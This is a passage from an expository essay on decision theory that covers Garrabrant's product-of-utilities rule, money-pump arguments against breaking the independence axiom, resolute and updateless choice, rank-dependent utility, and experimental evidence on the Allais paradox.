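Independence implies both conditions, but the two conditions also allow a mixture to be better than both A and B. Alice and Bob satisfy them. Garrabrant asked whether the axioms guarantee that a concave function of the probabilities represents the agent's preferences. A function is concave if its value for a mixture is never below the weighted average of its values for the things mixed. Every geometrically rational ranking has such a function, because weighted geometric averages of expected utilities are concave.

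The answer was no. Garrabrant himself found a ranking that satisfies all the conditions but has no concave function. Its lotteries have two prizes, and the score of a lottery with a chance x of the first prize is

u(x) = ½ − (x − ⅓)³(x − ⅔).

The score rises until x is 7/12 and then falls. It is the same at ⅓ and ⅔, but the curve is momentarily flat at ⅓ and falling steadily at ⅔. A concave curve cannot flatten out and then rise again. Relabelling the scores cannot make the curve concave, because lotteries with equal scores must keep equal scores. A change that makes the curve steeper at ⅓ would also make it drop vertically at ⅔ and then level off, which a concave curve cannot do either. Garrabrant doubted that any simple axioms about preferences would guarantee concavity. Sam Eisenstat later proved that, with finitely many outcomes, the first condition and the three standard axioms guarantee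 a quasi-concave function, whose value for a mixture never falls below the lower of the two values mixed.

Epstein and Segal had found axioms for a different family of rules. They kept expected utility for individuals and required social preferences to satisfy a strong version of ex ante Pareto. They replaced independence with two conditions. Under mixture symmetry, if two lotteries are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other pair of chances. Under randomization preference, if two lotteries are equally good for society but people disagree about which is better, an even mixture is better than both. Together with continuity, these conditions hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each of them and favours mixtures.

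The product of two expected utilities is quadratic, so Alice and Bob's rule belongs to this family. Boston for certain and a 58 per cent chance of Atlanta both score 0.20, and the best lottery lies halfway between them, at a 29 per cent chance of Atlanta. The symmetry disappears if Alice has two thirds of the weight. Atlanta for certain is as good as a 12 per cent chance of Atlanta, but the best lottery gives Atlanta a 61 per cent chance instead of the halfway 56. Epstein and Segal's axioms therefore support Garrabrant's rule for two equal parties but rule it out for this unequal pair.

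## Whether breaking independence leads to self-defeating choices

Alice and Bob seem easy to exploit. When Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, they plan to go to Atlanta if he doesn't get it. But once they learn that he didn't get it, they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Someone who knows this can charge them to switch. Many defenders of expected utility conclude that violating the independence axiom is irrational.

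### Boston for a penny

Suppose the couple can choose either fallback for free. If they choose Atlanta and the job falls through, a trader offers to let them go to Boston instead for a penny:

```
Choose a fallback
├─ Boston
│   ├─ 80%: California
│   └─ 20%: Boston
└─ Atlanta
    ├─ 80%: California
    └─ 20%: the trader offers Boston for a penny
        ├─ refuse: Atlanta
        └─ accept: Boston, less a penny
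```

They choose Atlanta. If the job falls through and they compare only the options that are left, they pay the penny. Their plan has become "California if possible, otherwise Boston, less a penny". They could have had the same plan without losing the penny by choosing Boston at the start.

Here they lose money only if the job falls through. The trader can make them lose either way by starting them on the Boston plan and charging a penny to switch to the Atlanta plan. If Bob gets the job, they have wasted the penny. If he doesn't, they pay a second penny to go to Boston after all.

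A couple who fall for this choose naively. A naive chooser picks the complete plan that looks best now and ignores whether she will later abandon it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at the last choice and works backwards. A sophisticated couple would refuse the trader's first offer because they foresee paying twice for a plan they already have. A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, even if a fresh comparison would later favour something else. A resolute couple would pay the first penny, which buys them a plan they prefer, and refuse to pay the second.

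### The premises of the argument

The argument from such cases to independence draws heavily on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the result is that an agent who satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism must obey independence. Dynamic consistency means that she carries out the plans she makes. Consequentialism, which here is not the moral theory, means that her choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. If the couple satisfy consequentialism, their choice of city after the bad news can't depend on California. If they are also dynamically consistent, their plan must match that choice, so it can't depend on California either.

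The trader's two offers do not exploit a sophisticated chooser, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a decision tree that does. Applied to Alice and Bob, it works as follows:

1. The couple already hold the Atlanta plan. The trader offers to make it final for a small fee, which they pay whether or not Bob gets the job.
2. If they decline and the job falls through, the trader offers to exchange Atlanta for Boston at no charge.

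A sophisticated couple know that they would accept the exchange. Declining the first offer would therefore leave them with the Boston plan, which they like less, so they pay the fee. Given their utilities, they would pay a fee that lowered each spouse's utility by up to about 0.05 in every outcome. Yet they could have kept the Atlanta plan without a fee by declining both offers.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Its author added a correction after a reader, Elliott Thornley, pointed out that such choosers can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

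The argument has several premises:

- If the couple prefer one plan to another, there is some fee they would pay to get it.
- Rational agents predict their later choices and take them into account, at least at points they can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- Rational agents who know the whole tree in advance don't pay a trader for something they could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force someone to choose irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.
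- Whether an option is rational at a given point does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.

The premise about predicting later choices assumes less than it may seem to. It doesn't require people to become rational again after a mistake, because the tree contains no further choices once the couple pay. The argument therefore avoids an objection that critics raise against this kind of reasoning, that someone who has made one irrational choice may well make another. Given the fourth premise, it is no defence to say that no such trader exists.

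In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that some versions of independence need much stronger assumptions than others. The couple violate even the weakest version, because their preference between two cities reverses completely when they add the same chance of California to each. The premises above are enough for that case. A similar argument applies to rank-dependent rules, but it needs an additional premise about dominance.

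Separability does most of the work. A resolute couple reject it, and they decline both offers:

| | Boston for a penny, after the news | A fee to make Atlanta final, before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Naive couple | Choose Atlanta at first, then pay for Boston | Decline, then exchange Atlanta for Boston |
| Sophisticated couple | Choose Boston at the start | Pay the fee |
| Resolute couple | Refuse and go to Atlanta | Decline both offers and go to Atlanta |

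### Paying not to know

The fee in Gustafsson's tree lets the couple settle their fallback before they hear about the job, so they would pay to choose with less information. Suppose a removal firm lets them name a fallback city either today or, at no extra charge, after Bob hears back. A sophisticated couple would name Atlanta today, because they know they would choose Boston if they waited.

Standard decision theory implies that one should always prefer to look at free information before deciding, as Neth (2023) explains in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*. An expected utility maximizer can ignore the information and do what she would have done without it, so looking cannot lower her expected utility. A sophisticated couple turn down the information because they do not trust themselves to ignore it.

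Neth thinks the standard rule wrongly recommends looking at information that is probably biased. This doesn't justify the couple's refusal to hear the news about Bob's job, because that news is accurate. Refusing accurate, free information is a serious problem, but it comes from combining their preferences with sophisticated choice. A resolute couple can hear the news and still go to Atlanta.

### Resolute choice and its critics

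Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. *On The Independence Axiom* uses this theory to argue that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. A trader cannot exploit an agent who always carries out her plans, even if those plans violate the axiom.

Gustafsson asks what makes the couple go to Atlanta when the time comes. If they prefer Boston by then, they act against their own preference by going to Atlanta. The plan served their ends when they adopted it, but they were choosing between plans then, and now they are choosing between Atlanta and Boston.

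Perhaps adopting the plan changed their preferences, so that they now prefer Atlanta. In that case they avoid exploitation only by giving up the preferences they were trying to defend. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes them unable to go to Boston. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people can usually abandon their plans. The couple could sign a binding contract, but his tree doesn't include that option. If the contract cost more than the trader's fee, they would still pay the fee.

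Agents who break independence might instead value keeping to their plans. Gustafsson replies that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it. He also rejects a preference for not being exploited, because a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

These objections are strong against someone who has no reason to keep her plan except that she made it. *On The Independence Axiom* answers that an agent's preference can concern the whole course of events. Such a preference never changes, and she never acts against it. The paper's example is someone who follows ergodicity economics and maximizes the growth of her wealth over time. A reader pointed out that expected utility maximizers stick to their plans too. To show that the growth maximizer violates independence, the paper would need a case in which a fresh comparison would favor abandoning her plan.

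The author replied that a growth maximizer evaluates gambles differently when wealth adds up than when it multiplies. If the common part of two gambles switches the process between additive and multiplicative, her preference between the remaining parts can reverse. Another reader doubted this, because someone with logarithmic utility also becomes almost risk-neutral over many small additive bets. For multiplicative bets, the growth maximizer is a Kelly bettor, who obeys independence, so she is a poor example of the benefits of violating it.

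In the author's other example, about a safety net, a person has a 90 per cent chance of some prize. She chooses beforehand what she gets otherwise, either $5,000 or an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth. He thinks she can afford the gamble if the prize is $1 million, but not if it is nothing. A reader objected that the gamble gives her a 5 per cent chance of halving her wealth whatever the prize is. She receives the $1 million only when she doesn't face the gamble, so the money can't protect her from losing. The couple's case is more persuasive, because Bob's chance of California affects how well the plan treats him compared with Alice.

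Someone with circular preferences can also avoid losing money by resolving to refuse every trade, so anyone who defends Alice and Bob by appealing to resolute choice can't use money pumps to defend transitivity. But there is another reason to reject circular preferences. A resolute chooser needs a best plan to follow, and someone with circular preferences may find every available plan worse than some other. Alice and Bob don't have this problem because they can rank all their plans by the product of their expected utilities.

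### Whether a lost chance still matters

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that what might have happened can rationally affect a choice. As Gustafsson recounts Machina's example, which was adapted from Diamond's, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose one. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail should get the treat, and the mother now prefers to give it to her rather than to Benjamin. This new preference seems to depend on Benjamin having had a chance and lost.

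If the mother considered only what was still possible, she would want to toss again after every result. Alice and Bob would have the same problem if there were no job in California, because they would rather draw lots between Atlanta and Boston than have either for certain. If the draw selected Boston, they would prefer to draw again and would pay a little to do so. The same would happen after every draw, so they would never move. Anyone who defends fair lotteries has to explain why people should accept the result, and an agent who ignores everything that is no longer possible has no reason to accept it.

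Gustafsson counts fairness as part of the outcome, much as Broome does in response to Diamond's case. He would treat two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. If the mother's preference is rational, then getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and her choice doesn't depend on branches of the tree she can no longer reach.

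Alice and Bob can also use this reply. If they may rationally care about Bob's lost chance, the lost chance becomes part of their outcomes. They then no longer violate independence, and they don't want to buy Boston from the trader.

The money pump therefore works against the couple only if it is irrational for them to care about Bob's lost chance. A defender of independence has to argue for that directly. Gustafsson's objection to caring about plans for their own sake doesn't show it, because the couple choose Atlanta to treat Alice fairly, and they would have that reason even if they had never made a plan.

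### Updateless policies

Garrabrant answers the money pump argument by saying that the couple don't want to switch. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best across all the ways things could have gone, and it still cares about all of them after it learns which one is real. In the possible worlds where Bob gets the job, he does very well, so he can accept a worse result in this one. On this view, the couple are happy to go to Atlanta and do not act against their preferences.

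This goes further than McClennen's theory because it doesn't require the couple to have made a plan. Garrabrant imagines that Bob gets the job and they decide to move to California without discussing any alternative. Overnight the funding disappears and the employer withdraws the offer. The couple ask what fallback they would have chosen in advance, and go to Atlanta.

In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he argues that the case for utility relies on a hidden assumption that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently." This assumption is close to Gustafsson's separability premise.

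There is a good case for rejecting the premise in some situations. In a well-known example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He can predict her behaviour accurately and will rescue her only if she will pay him $100 once they reach town. If she considers only what is still possible, she won't pay when she gets there, because he has already rescued her. The driver foresees this and leaves her to die. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver would rescue her.

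But this example doesn't justify violating independence, because the traveller can value her life at $1 million, maximize expected utility over complete policies, and choose the policy of paying. One reader of *On The Independence Axiom* argued more generally that updateless agents can still have a utility function and obey the axiom when they choose among policies. The traveller's rescue also depends on the driver's prediction of what she will do later. By contrast, nobody offers Bob a job because he is willing to live in Atlanta. The couple's reason for going there has to come from fairness between them, and being updateless only allows them to act on it.

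Garrabrant therefore has to defend the claim that possibilities keep their importance after they have been ruled out, and say when the agent should imagine choosing its policy. Another reader objected that resolute choice gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes her strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob must pick one city for every case in which Bob doesn't get the job. They pick Boston if they decide when he has a 10 per cent chance of the job, but Atlanta if they decide after an interview has raised it to 80 per cent. A resolute couple can use the chance he had on the day they made their plan, but an updateless couple who never made a plan have no such day to use.

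### Sequences that make everyone worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Ex post prioritarians apply this priority to the wellbeing people end up with, while ex ante prioritarians apply it to each person's expected wellbeing and then add up the results. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that the ex ante view can prescribe a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expected wellbeing.

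Garrabrant's rule for groups has the same form. Maximizing the product of people's expected utilities is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone whose expected utility is low. The two views may still use different quantities, since prioritarians compare people's levels of wellbeing, whereas Garrabrant's rule doesn't require utilities to be comparable between people.

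For example, suppose Ann and Bob will toss a fair coin and then choose between an equal and an unequal division. The numbers are Ann's utility followed by Bob's:

| | Unequal division | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Tails | 1 and 9 | 4 and 4 |

Before the toss, always choosing the unequal division gives each of them an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25. Always choosing the equal division gives each of them 4, for a product of 16. Once the coin has landed, the unequal division has a product of 9, while the equal one still has 16. If they apply the rule again at that point, they choose the equal division whichever side comes up. Each then has an expected utility of 4, when both could have had 5.

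Even sophisticated choosers, who foresee that they will choose the equal division, cannot prevent it unless someone offers them a way to commit themselves. Each would give up almost a full unit of utility to be able to commit.

This form of the objection does not apply to Garrabrant's rule when the group chooses a complete policy and keeps to it, as in resolute or updateless choice. If another available policy gave everyone a higher expected utility, the product of those utilities would also be higher, so the group would have chosen that policy instead.

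The protection has drawbacks. If the coin lands heads, Bob gets 1 when he could have had 4, because of what he would have received on tails. He has a reason to accept the result because he agreed to good odds, but he may still refuse if nobody can enforce the agreement. The rule also allows large inequalities in what people end up with. Someone who cares about those inequalities will prefer the equal division both before and after the toss, even though it makes everyone's prospects worse.

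### By what standard a sure loss is a failure

Money-pump arguments are usually meant to show a failure of instrumental rationality, which is taking the best means to one's ends. Thoma argues in *Advice for the Steady* (2017) that these arguments rely on two different ideas of what those ends are.

Decision theorists commonly judge an agent's choices by her preferences among the options themselves, such as lotteries or plans. Thoma argues that the sure-loss argument for independence fails by this standard. A sophisticated couple who pay the trader's fee choose the option they prefer, given what they will do later. The loss looks irrational because we assume they want to keep their money, which is a more basic desire about one feature of the outcomes.

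If basic desires are the standard, needlessly losing money is a failure. But it is no longer clear that the couple should follow their ranking of Boston and Atlanta at every step. The ranking may not fully reflect what they want, so they might do better by going against it at a crucial moment or changing it temporarily. This undermines Gustafsson's claim that it is irrational to choose against one's preference. He assumes that an agent's preferences already include everything she cares about, whereas Thoma allows that they may not.

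Thoma concludes that independence is required only of agents who want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time and across situations. If Alice and Bob want to favour Boston over Atlanta whatever else might have happened, they should satisfy the axiom. They may want this for practical reasons, since it makes them easier to predict and means they don't have to remember every outcome that could have happened but didn't. If taking turns matters more to them than being predictable, they can go to Atlanta and still be pursuing their ends.

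## Rank-dependent rules and the evidence on how people choose

Alice and Bob break the independence axiom because two people have a claim on the result. The choices Allais posed in 1953 suggest that many people also break it when choosing only for themselves and only for money.

### The Allais choices

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

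| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain million for a 10 per cent chance of five million. But when they will probably get nothing either way, they accept a 10 per cent chance of winning instead of 11 per cent if the prize is much larger.

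No utility function fits this pattern. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she prefers A to B, then

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

If she prefers D to C, then

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

These two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so the diminishing value of money can't explain the choices.

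The table also shows the argument against choosing A and D. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If she ignores those tickets, the two choices are identical. Leonard Savage had built his version of expected utility theory on this reasoning, but when Allais questioned him in 1952, he made choices that violated it. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) uses this remark to introduce its experiment. Allais thought that a rational person could choose A and D without making an error.

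### Weighting outcomes by rank

Replacing each outcome's probability with some function of it, such as its square, is a simple way to allow for such choices, but it can lead someone to prefer a sure amount to a gamble that always pays more. Someone who squares the probability of each outcome values an even chance of £100 or £101 at 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = £50.25. She would rather have £60 for certain, although the gamble pays at least £100.

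Quiggin's rank-dependent utility avoids this by applying the weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Number the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The value of the lottery is

u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, because she is certain to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p² and every extra pound has the same value to her, the even chance of £100 or £101 is worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = £100.25.

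In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) uses the same formula and calls it risk-weighted expected utility. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, while Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief. She also presents the rule as an account of rational choice, whereas other rank-dependent theories mainly describe behaviour.

In her example, someone with a dull job of utility 4 could join a start-up instead. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing, which has a utility of 1. It has a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7). The worker will get the first unit of utility whatever happens, has an 80 per cent chance of at least three more, and so on:

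| Benefit | Chance of getting it | Weight if r(p) = p | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 unit | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 3 units | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Next 2 units | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Last 1 unit | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Value of the start-up | | 4.01 | 3.10 | 4.88 |

An expected utility maximizer slightly prefers the start-up to the dull job. Someone who squares the chances prefers the dull job, and someone who takes their square roots strongly prefers the start-up.

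The squared function also yields Allais's pattern. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. A is worth 1. B offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985. The agent therefore chooses A. In the other pair, C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.012 and D is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015, so she chooses D. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would choose B and D.

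The pattern arises because a percentage point of probability matters more to this agent near certainty. The weight drops by 0.02 when her chance of at least $1 million falls from 100 to 99 per cent, but by only 0.002 when her chance of winning falls from 11 to 10 per cent.

### An attitude to the spread of outcomes

Buchak treats r as a third part of an agent's psychology, alongside how much the agent values each outcome and how likely the agent thinks it is. It measures how far the agent will trade what happens in the worse cases against what happens in the better ones. If r(p) = p², the worse outcome of a fair coin bet gets a weight of three quarters and the better outcome one quarter. The agent's caution is an attitude to how the outcomes are spread, not a dislike of risk as something extra, because all the value still lies in the outcomes.

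Buchak suggests two ways to understand this attitude. The agent may be balancing prudence, which protects her against the worst cases, and venturesomeness, which makes the best cases as good as possible. Or she may be deciding how to distribute benefits among her possible future selves. The second idea resembles Garrabrant's defence of Kelly betting, but Garrabrant gives each possible self a share equal to its probability, while Buchak lets the agent decide how much extra weight to give the unluckier selves.

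An agent cannot choose an attitude to risk for other people. Buchak applies the same formula to societies, with the share of the population in place of the probability. She argues that anyone choosing for strangers should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, which gives more weight to benefits for the relatively worse off. She uses this to explain Erik Nord's finding that people evaluating health policies counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, although most were much less cautious about their own prospects. The explanation depends on her claim about choosing for strangers, which someone could reject while accepting her theory of individual choice.

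Rank-dependent weights also help explain Rabin's puzzle about small bets. Suppose each extra dollar is worth the same to someone with r(p) = p². She refuses any coin toss unless she could win more than three times what she could lose. She therefore declines to risk $100 to win $105, but unlike Rabin's expected utility maximizer, she will risk $2,000 to win $6,100. But this explanation works only if she considers the small bet separately from the other risks she faces. If her wealth is already very uncertain, a small bet hardly changes the ranking of her possible outcomes, and she will accept it under this rule.

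### Mixtures and betweenness

In Buchak's formula, each outcome's weight is r applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the chance of doing better. These weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a lottery cannot be worth more than its best outcome. Her agent may be indifferent between two equally good sure outcomes and a coin toss between them, but unlike Alice and Bob, she can never prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. The rule respects stochastic dominance because r never decreases as the chance of doing at least as well rises.

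The rule does allow unusual attitudes to mixtures of gambles. If r(p) = p², a certain utility of 0.25 is as good as an even chance of 1 or 0. But tossing a coin to decide between the two is worth only 0.19, so the agent would give up some utility to avoid the toss. If r(p) = √p, a certain 0.71 is as good as the same even chance, and the coin toss is worth 0.76, more than either option. Neither case violates dominance, because the certain utility and the gamble are each better in some respect.

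Other theories rule out both of these results by keeping betweenness, so that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each. In weighted utility, each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility, and a lottery's value is the sum of the terms pᵢwᵢuᵢ divided by the sum of the terms pᵢwᵢ. If getting nothing has a weight of 6 and each of the two prizes has a weight of 1, then with the utilities used above, A is worth 1 and B 0.99, while D is worth 0.027 and C 0.020. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion also satisfies betweenness and gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than the lottery as a whole. Machina's 1982 approach drops betweenness and assumes only that preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities. The agent evaluates small changes to any lottery approximately as an expected utility maximizer would, using a "local utility function" that may differ from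 one lottery to another. Allais's pattern can arise if these functions imply more caution as the lotteries get better.

### Buchak's defence and the objections to it

Buchak argues that an agent who knows the value and probability of each outcome must still decide how to combine them into a single value. Weighting each outcome's value by its probability is only one way, and Buchak sees "no reason to privilege a linear risk function". She does accept some limits on attitudes to risk. An agent who never leaves the house for fear of a car accident may be perfectly consistent, but she is unreasonable, like someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Between such extremes, Buchak thinks many attitudes are reasonable.

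A critic can reply that probability is the obvious measure of how much an outcome should count. Suppose a fair coin gives a utility of 5 on tails. With r(p) = p², raising the heads prize from 4 to 5 adds 0.75 to the value of the toss, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.25. Heads is as likely as before, and the second extra unit of utility is by definition as large as the first. The only change is that heads has become the better side. Buchak can answer that the second unit improves the agent's best case instead of her worst. That justifies giving the unit less weight only if it matters what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, and defenders of independence deny that it does.

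Another objection is that people who choose A and D may be expected utility maximizers after all. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and may bitterly regret it. If nothing-with-regret has a utility of −5, B's expected utility is only 0.99 and A is the better choice. Winning nothing with D brings no such regret, because she would probably have won nothing with C either. This plausibly explains many people's choices, but not the choice of someone who would still pick A if she knew she would never learn which ticket she had drawn or feel any regret. A defender of expected utility must either call this person irrational or find something else to include in the outcome.

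A third problem is that the right choice under the rule depends on which risks the agent considers together. Suppose she can choose between a utility of 1 for certain and an even chance of 3 or nothing, and r(p) = p². The gamble is worth 0.75, so she refuses it. Suppose instead that she faces three such choices, the gambles are independent, and the utilities are added together. Taking all three gambles is worth 3.09, while refusing them all is worth 3, so she should accept them. As the number of gambles grows, the average result becomes almost certain, and she behaves more and more like an expected utility maximizer.

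Over a lifetime of small, independent risks, there is little reason to weight outcomes by rank, and someone who judges each risk separately will almost certainly do worse. Buchak's theory still has an important but narrower role in choices that are rare or involve very large risks. Few people choose between a secure career and a start-up often enough for their luck to even out, and a large enough risk can outweigh everything else in a person's life.

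### How often people break independence

Allais's pattern depends on how experimenters set up the choices. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding", as Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) reports. It tends to appear when the prizes are large but hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one. When the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the highest and lowest prizes, people tend to violate independence in the opposite direction.

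Random mistakes can also look like a preference. Suppose everyone really prefers A to B and C to D, but chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time between A and B, where one option is a certain million, and 30 per cent of the time between C and D, where both are long shots. Then 28.5 per cent of people will choose A and D, and only 3.5 per cent will choose B and C, although nobody's preferences violate independence. Researchers can instead ask people how much they value each option. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares this method with asking people to choose.

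*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the axioms together instead of looking only for violations of independence. The February 2025 draft reported on 168 students in California. In each of 50 rounds, each student divided a budget between three accounts. One account, chosen at random with equal chances, would pay out the tokens in it. Tokens cost more in some accounts than in others, and the prices changed every round. At the end, each student received the payment from one round.

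The researchers measured consistency by how far they had to shrink a student's budgets before her choices fitted a theory. A score of 0.95 means that a cut of 5 per cent was enough. They calculated scores for three increasingly strict standards:

| Standard | Students with a perfect score | Students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some stable ranking of the options | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| A stable ranking that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
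| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Students broke dominance whenever they bought more tokens in an expensive account than in a cheap one. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, swapping the two amounts would have given the same chances for less money. On average, fitting a student's choices to a ranking that respects dominance required a cut of 12.5 per cent, and fitting them to expected utility required only another 2.3 percentage points. The first cut was larger than the second for 85 per cent of students.

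Rank-dependent utility and its main rivals all respect dominance, so they can explain at most the small remaining gap. In a separate analysis of the same data, Keaton Ellis, Kariv and Erkut Ozbay found that expected utility captured 85.1 per cent of the predictable variation in choices, compared with 85.2 per cent for the alternatives. The alternatives fit some individuals better. One student repeatedly put equal amounts into two of the three accounts even when their prices differed, which someone who gives extra weight to worse outcomes might do.

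This is strong evidence against using rank-dependent utility as a general description of how people invest. It is weaker evidence about the choices Allais posed, because those involve a guaranteed prize and a 1 per cent risk of losing it, while each of the three accounts had a one-third chance of paying. In a smaller dataset of 46 people whose two accounts had unequal chances of paying, departures from independence were about as large as the other departures.

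### Mistakes or considered preferences

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked whether people who break an axiom would want to follow it. They explained six axioms to 110 participants, using coloured circles in place of lotteries. For each axiom, participants could let the rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. The participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Anyone who had selected an axiom and then broken it saw the conflict and could change the lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both, or change nothing.

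Participants selected the axioms about 85 per cent of the time. They selected deliberately absurd "control" rules, such as one that reverses transitivity, only about 10 per cent of the time. Those who selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't. When they saw a conflict, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases and renounced the axiom in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict unresolved.

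Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they warn against generalizing. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, comparing how often people revised choices that broke an axiom with how often they revised choices that broke its control rule. They found a reliable difference for only two axioms, transitivity and the requirement that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They found no such evidence for independence, so the warning is important there. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the original results but tested only the axiom about removing options.

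Bayle and colleagues suggest that violations of the more complicated axioms may be harder to recognize. Other evidence is mixed. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found that people often kept choices that violated independence even after hearing Savage's argument for the axiom. But in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) split the axioms into simpler steps and let survey participants reconsider hypothetical choices that conflicted with the axioms. On average, the participants' choices became more consistent with the axioms.

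In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because they thought it made the axioms look too attractive. Their main experiment, in Bonn in November 2022, had 237 participants and prizes of up to €60. They removed the absurd rules, called each axiom a "choice assistant" and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they might regret. Participants could revise every relevant choice, even if they had rejected an axiom from the start.

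One of the four axioms was branch independence, which says that changing a payoff shared by two lotteries should not reverse the preference between them. Allais's choices break this axiom because the preference reverses when the shared payoff on tickets 12 to 100 changes from $1 million to nothing. Branch independence was selected by 40 per cent of participants, compared with 83 per cent for dominance, and 40 per cent also broke it at least once. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and finally rejected it, and as a mistake if the person corrected their choices and finally endorsed it. Of the violations of branch independence that fitted either definition, 91 per cent were intentional.

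The results are less clear when counted by participant. Of the 237 participants, 26 never broke any of the four axioms, 26 treated all their violations as mistakes, and 55 stood by all of theirs. The other 130 fit none of these groups. The headline result that about half of participants intentionally break the axioms leaves out these 130.

The method also affects the result. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had selected branch independence at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck would have done, the intentional share fell from 91 to 63 per cent, which was not significantly different from half. Excluding people who reject an axiom seems a poor way to find out whether people reject it. But someone may reject a choice assistant because she prefers to make her own decisions, even if she agrees with the axiom behind it.

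### What the evidence can show about rationality

The number of people who break an axiom is weak evidence about whether breaking it is rational. No student in the Californian experiment perfectly followed a stable ranking that respects dominance, but that doesn't make it rational to pay more for the same chances. Even if most violations of independence turned out to be mistakes, Buchak's theory could still be right, because she claims only that a careful person may weight outcomes by rank.

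People's considered judgements are better evidence, since both sides appeal to them. Someone who understands Savage's argument and still prefers A and D has not simply overlooked something, but her persistence doesn't prove her right. In the Bonn experiment, 45 per cent of the clear violations of dominance were also intentional by the researchers' definition, and Buchak's own rule forbids those choices. If Buchak defended choosing A and D only on the ground that people persist in it, she would have to accept those violations too. Her case against independence therefore has to rest on the reasons for caring about worst cases, however many people share them.

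These experiments provide even less evidence about Garrabrant's rule. They involve one person's modest winnings, not a couple's future or a conflict between someone's deepest aims. The clearest sign that someone follows his rule would be preferring a coin toss between two options to getting either one for certain, but Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their design cannot detect a preference for randomizing.

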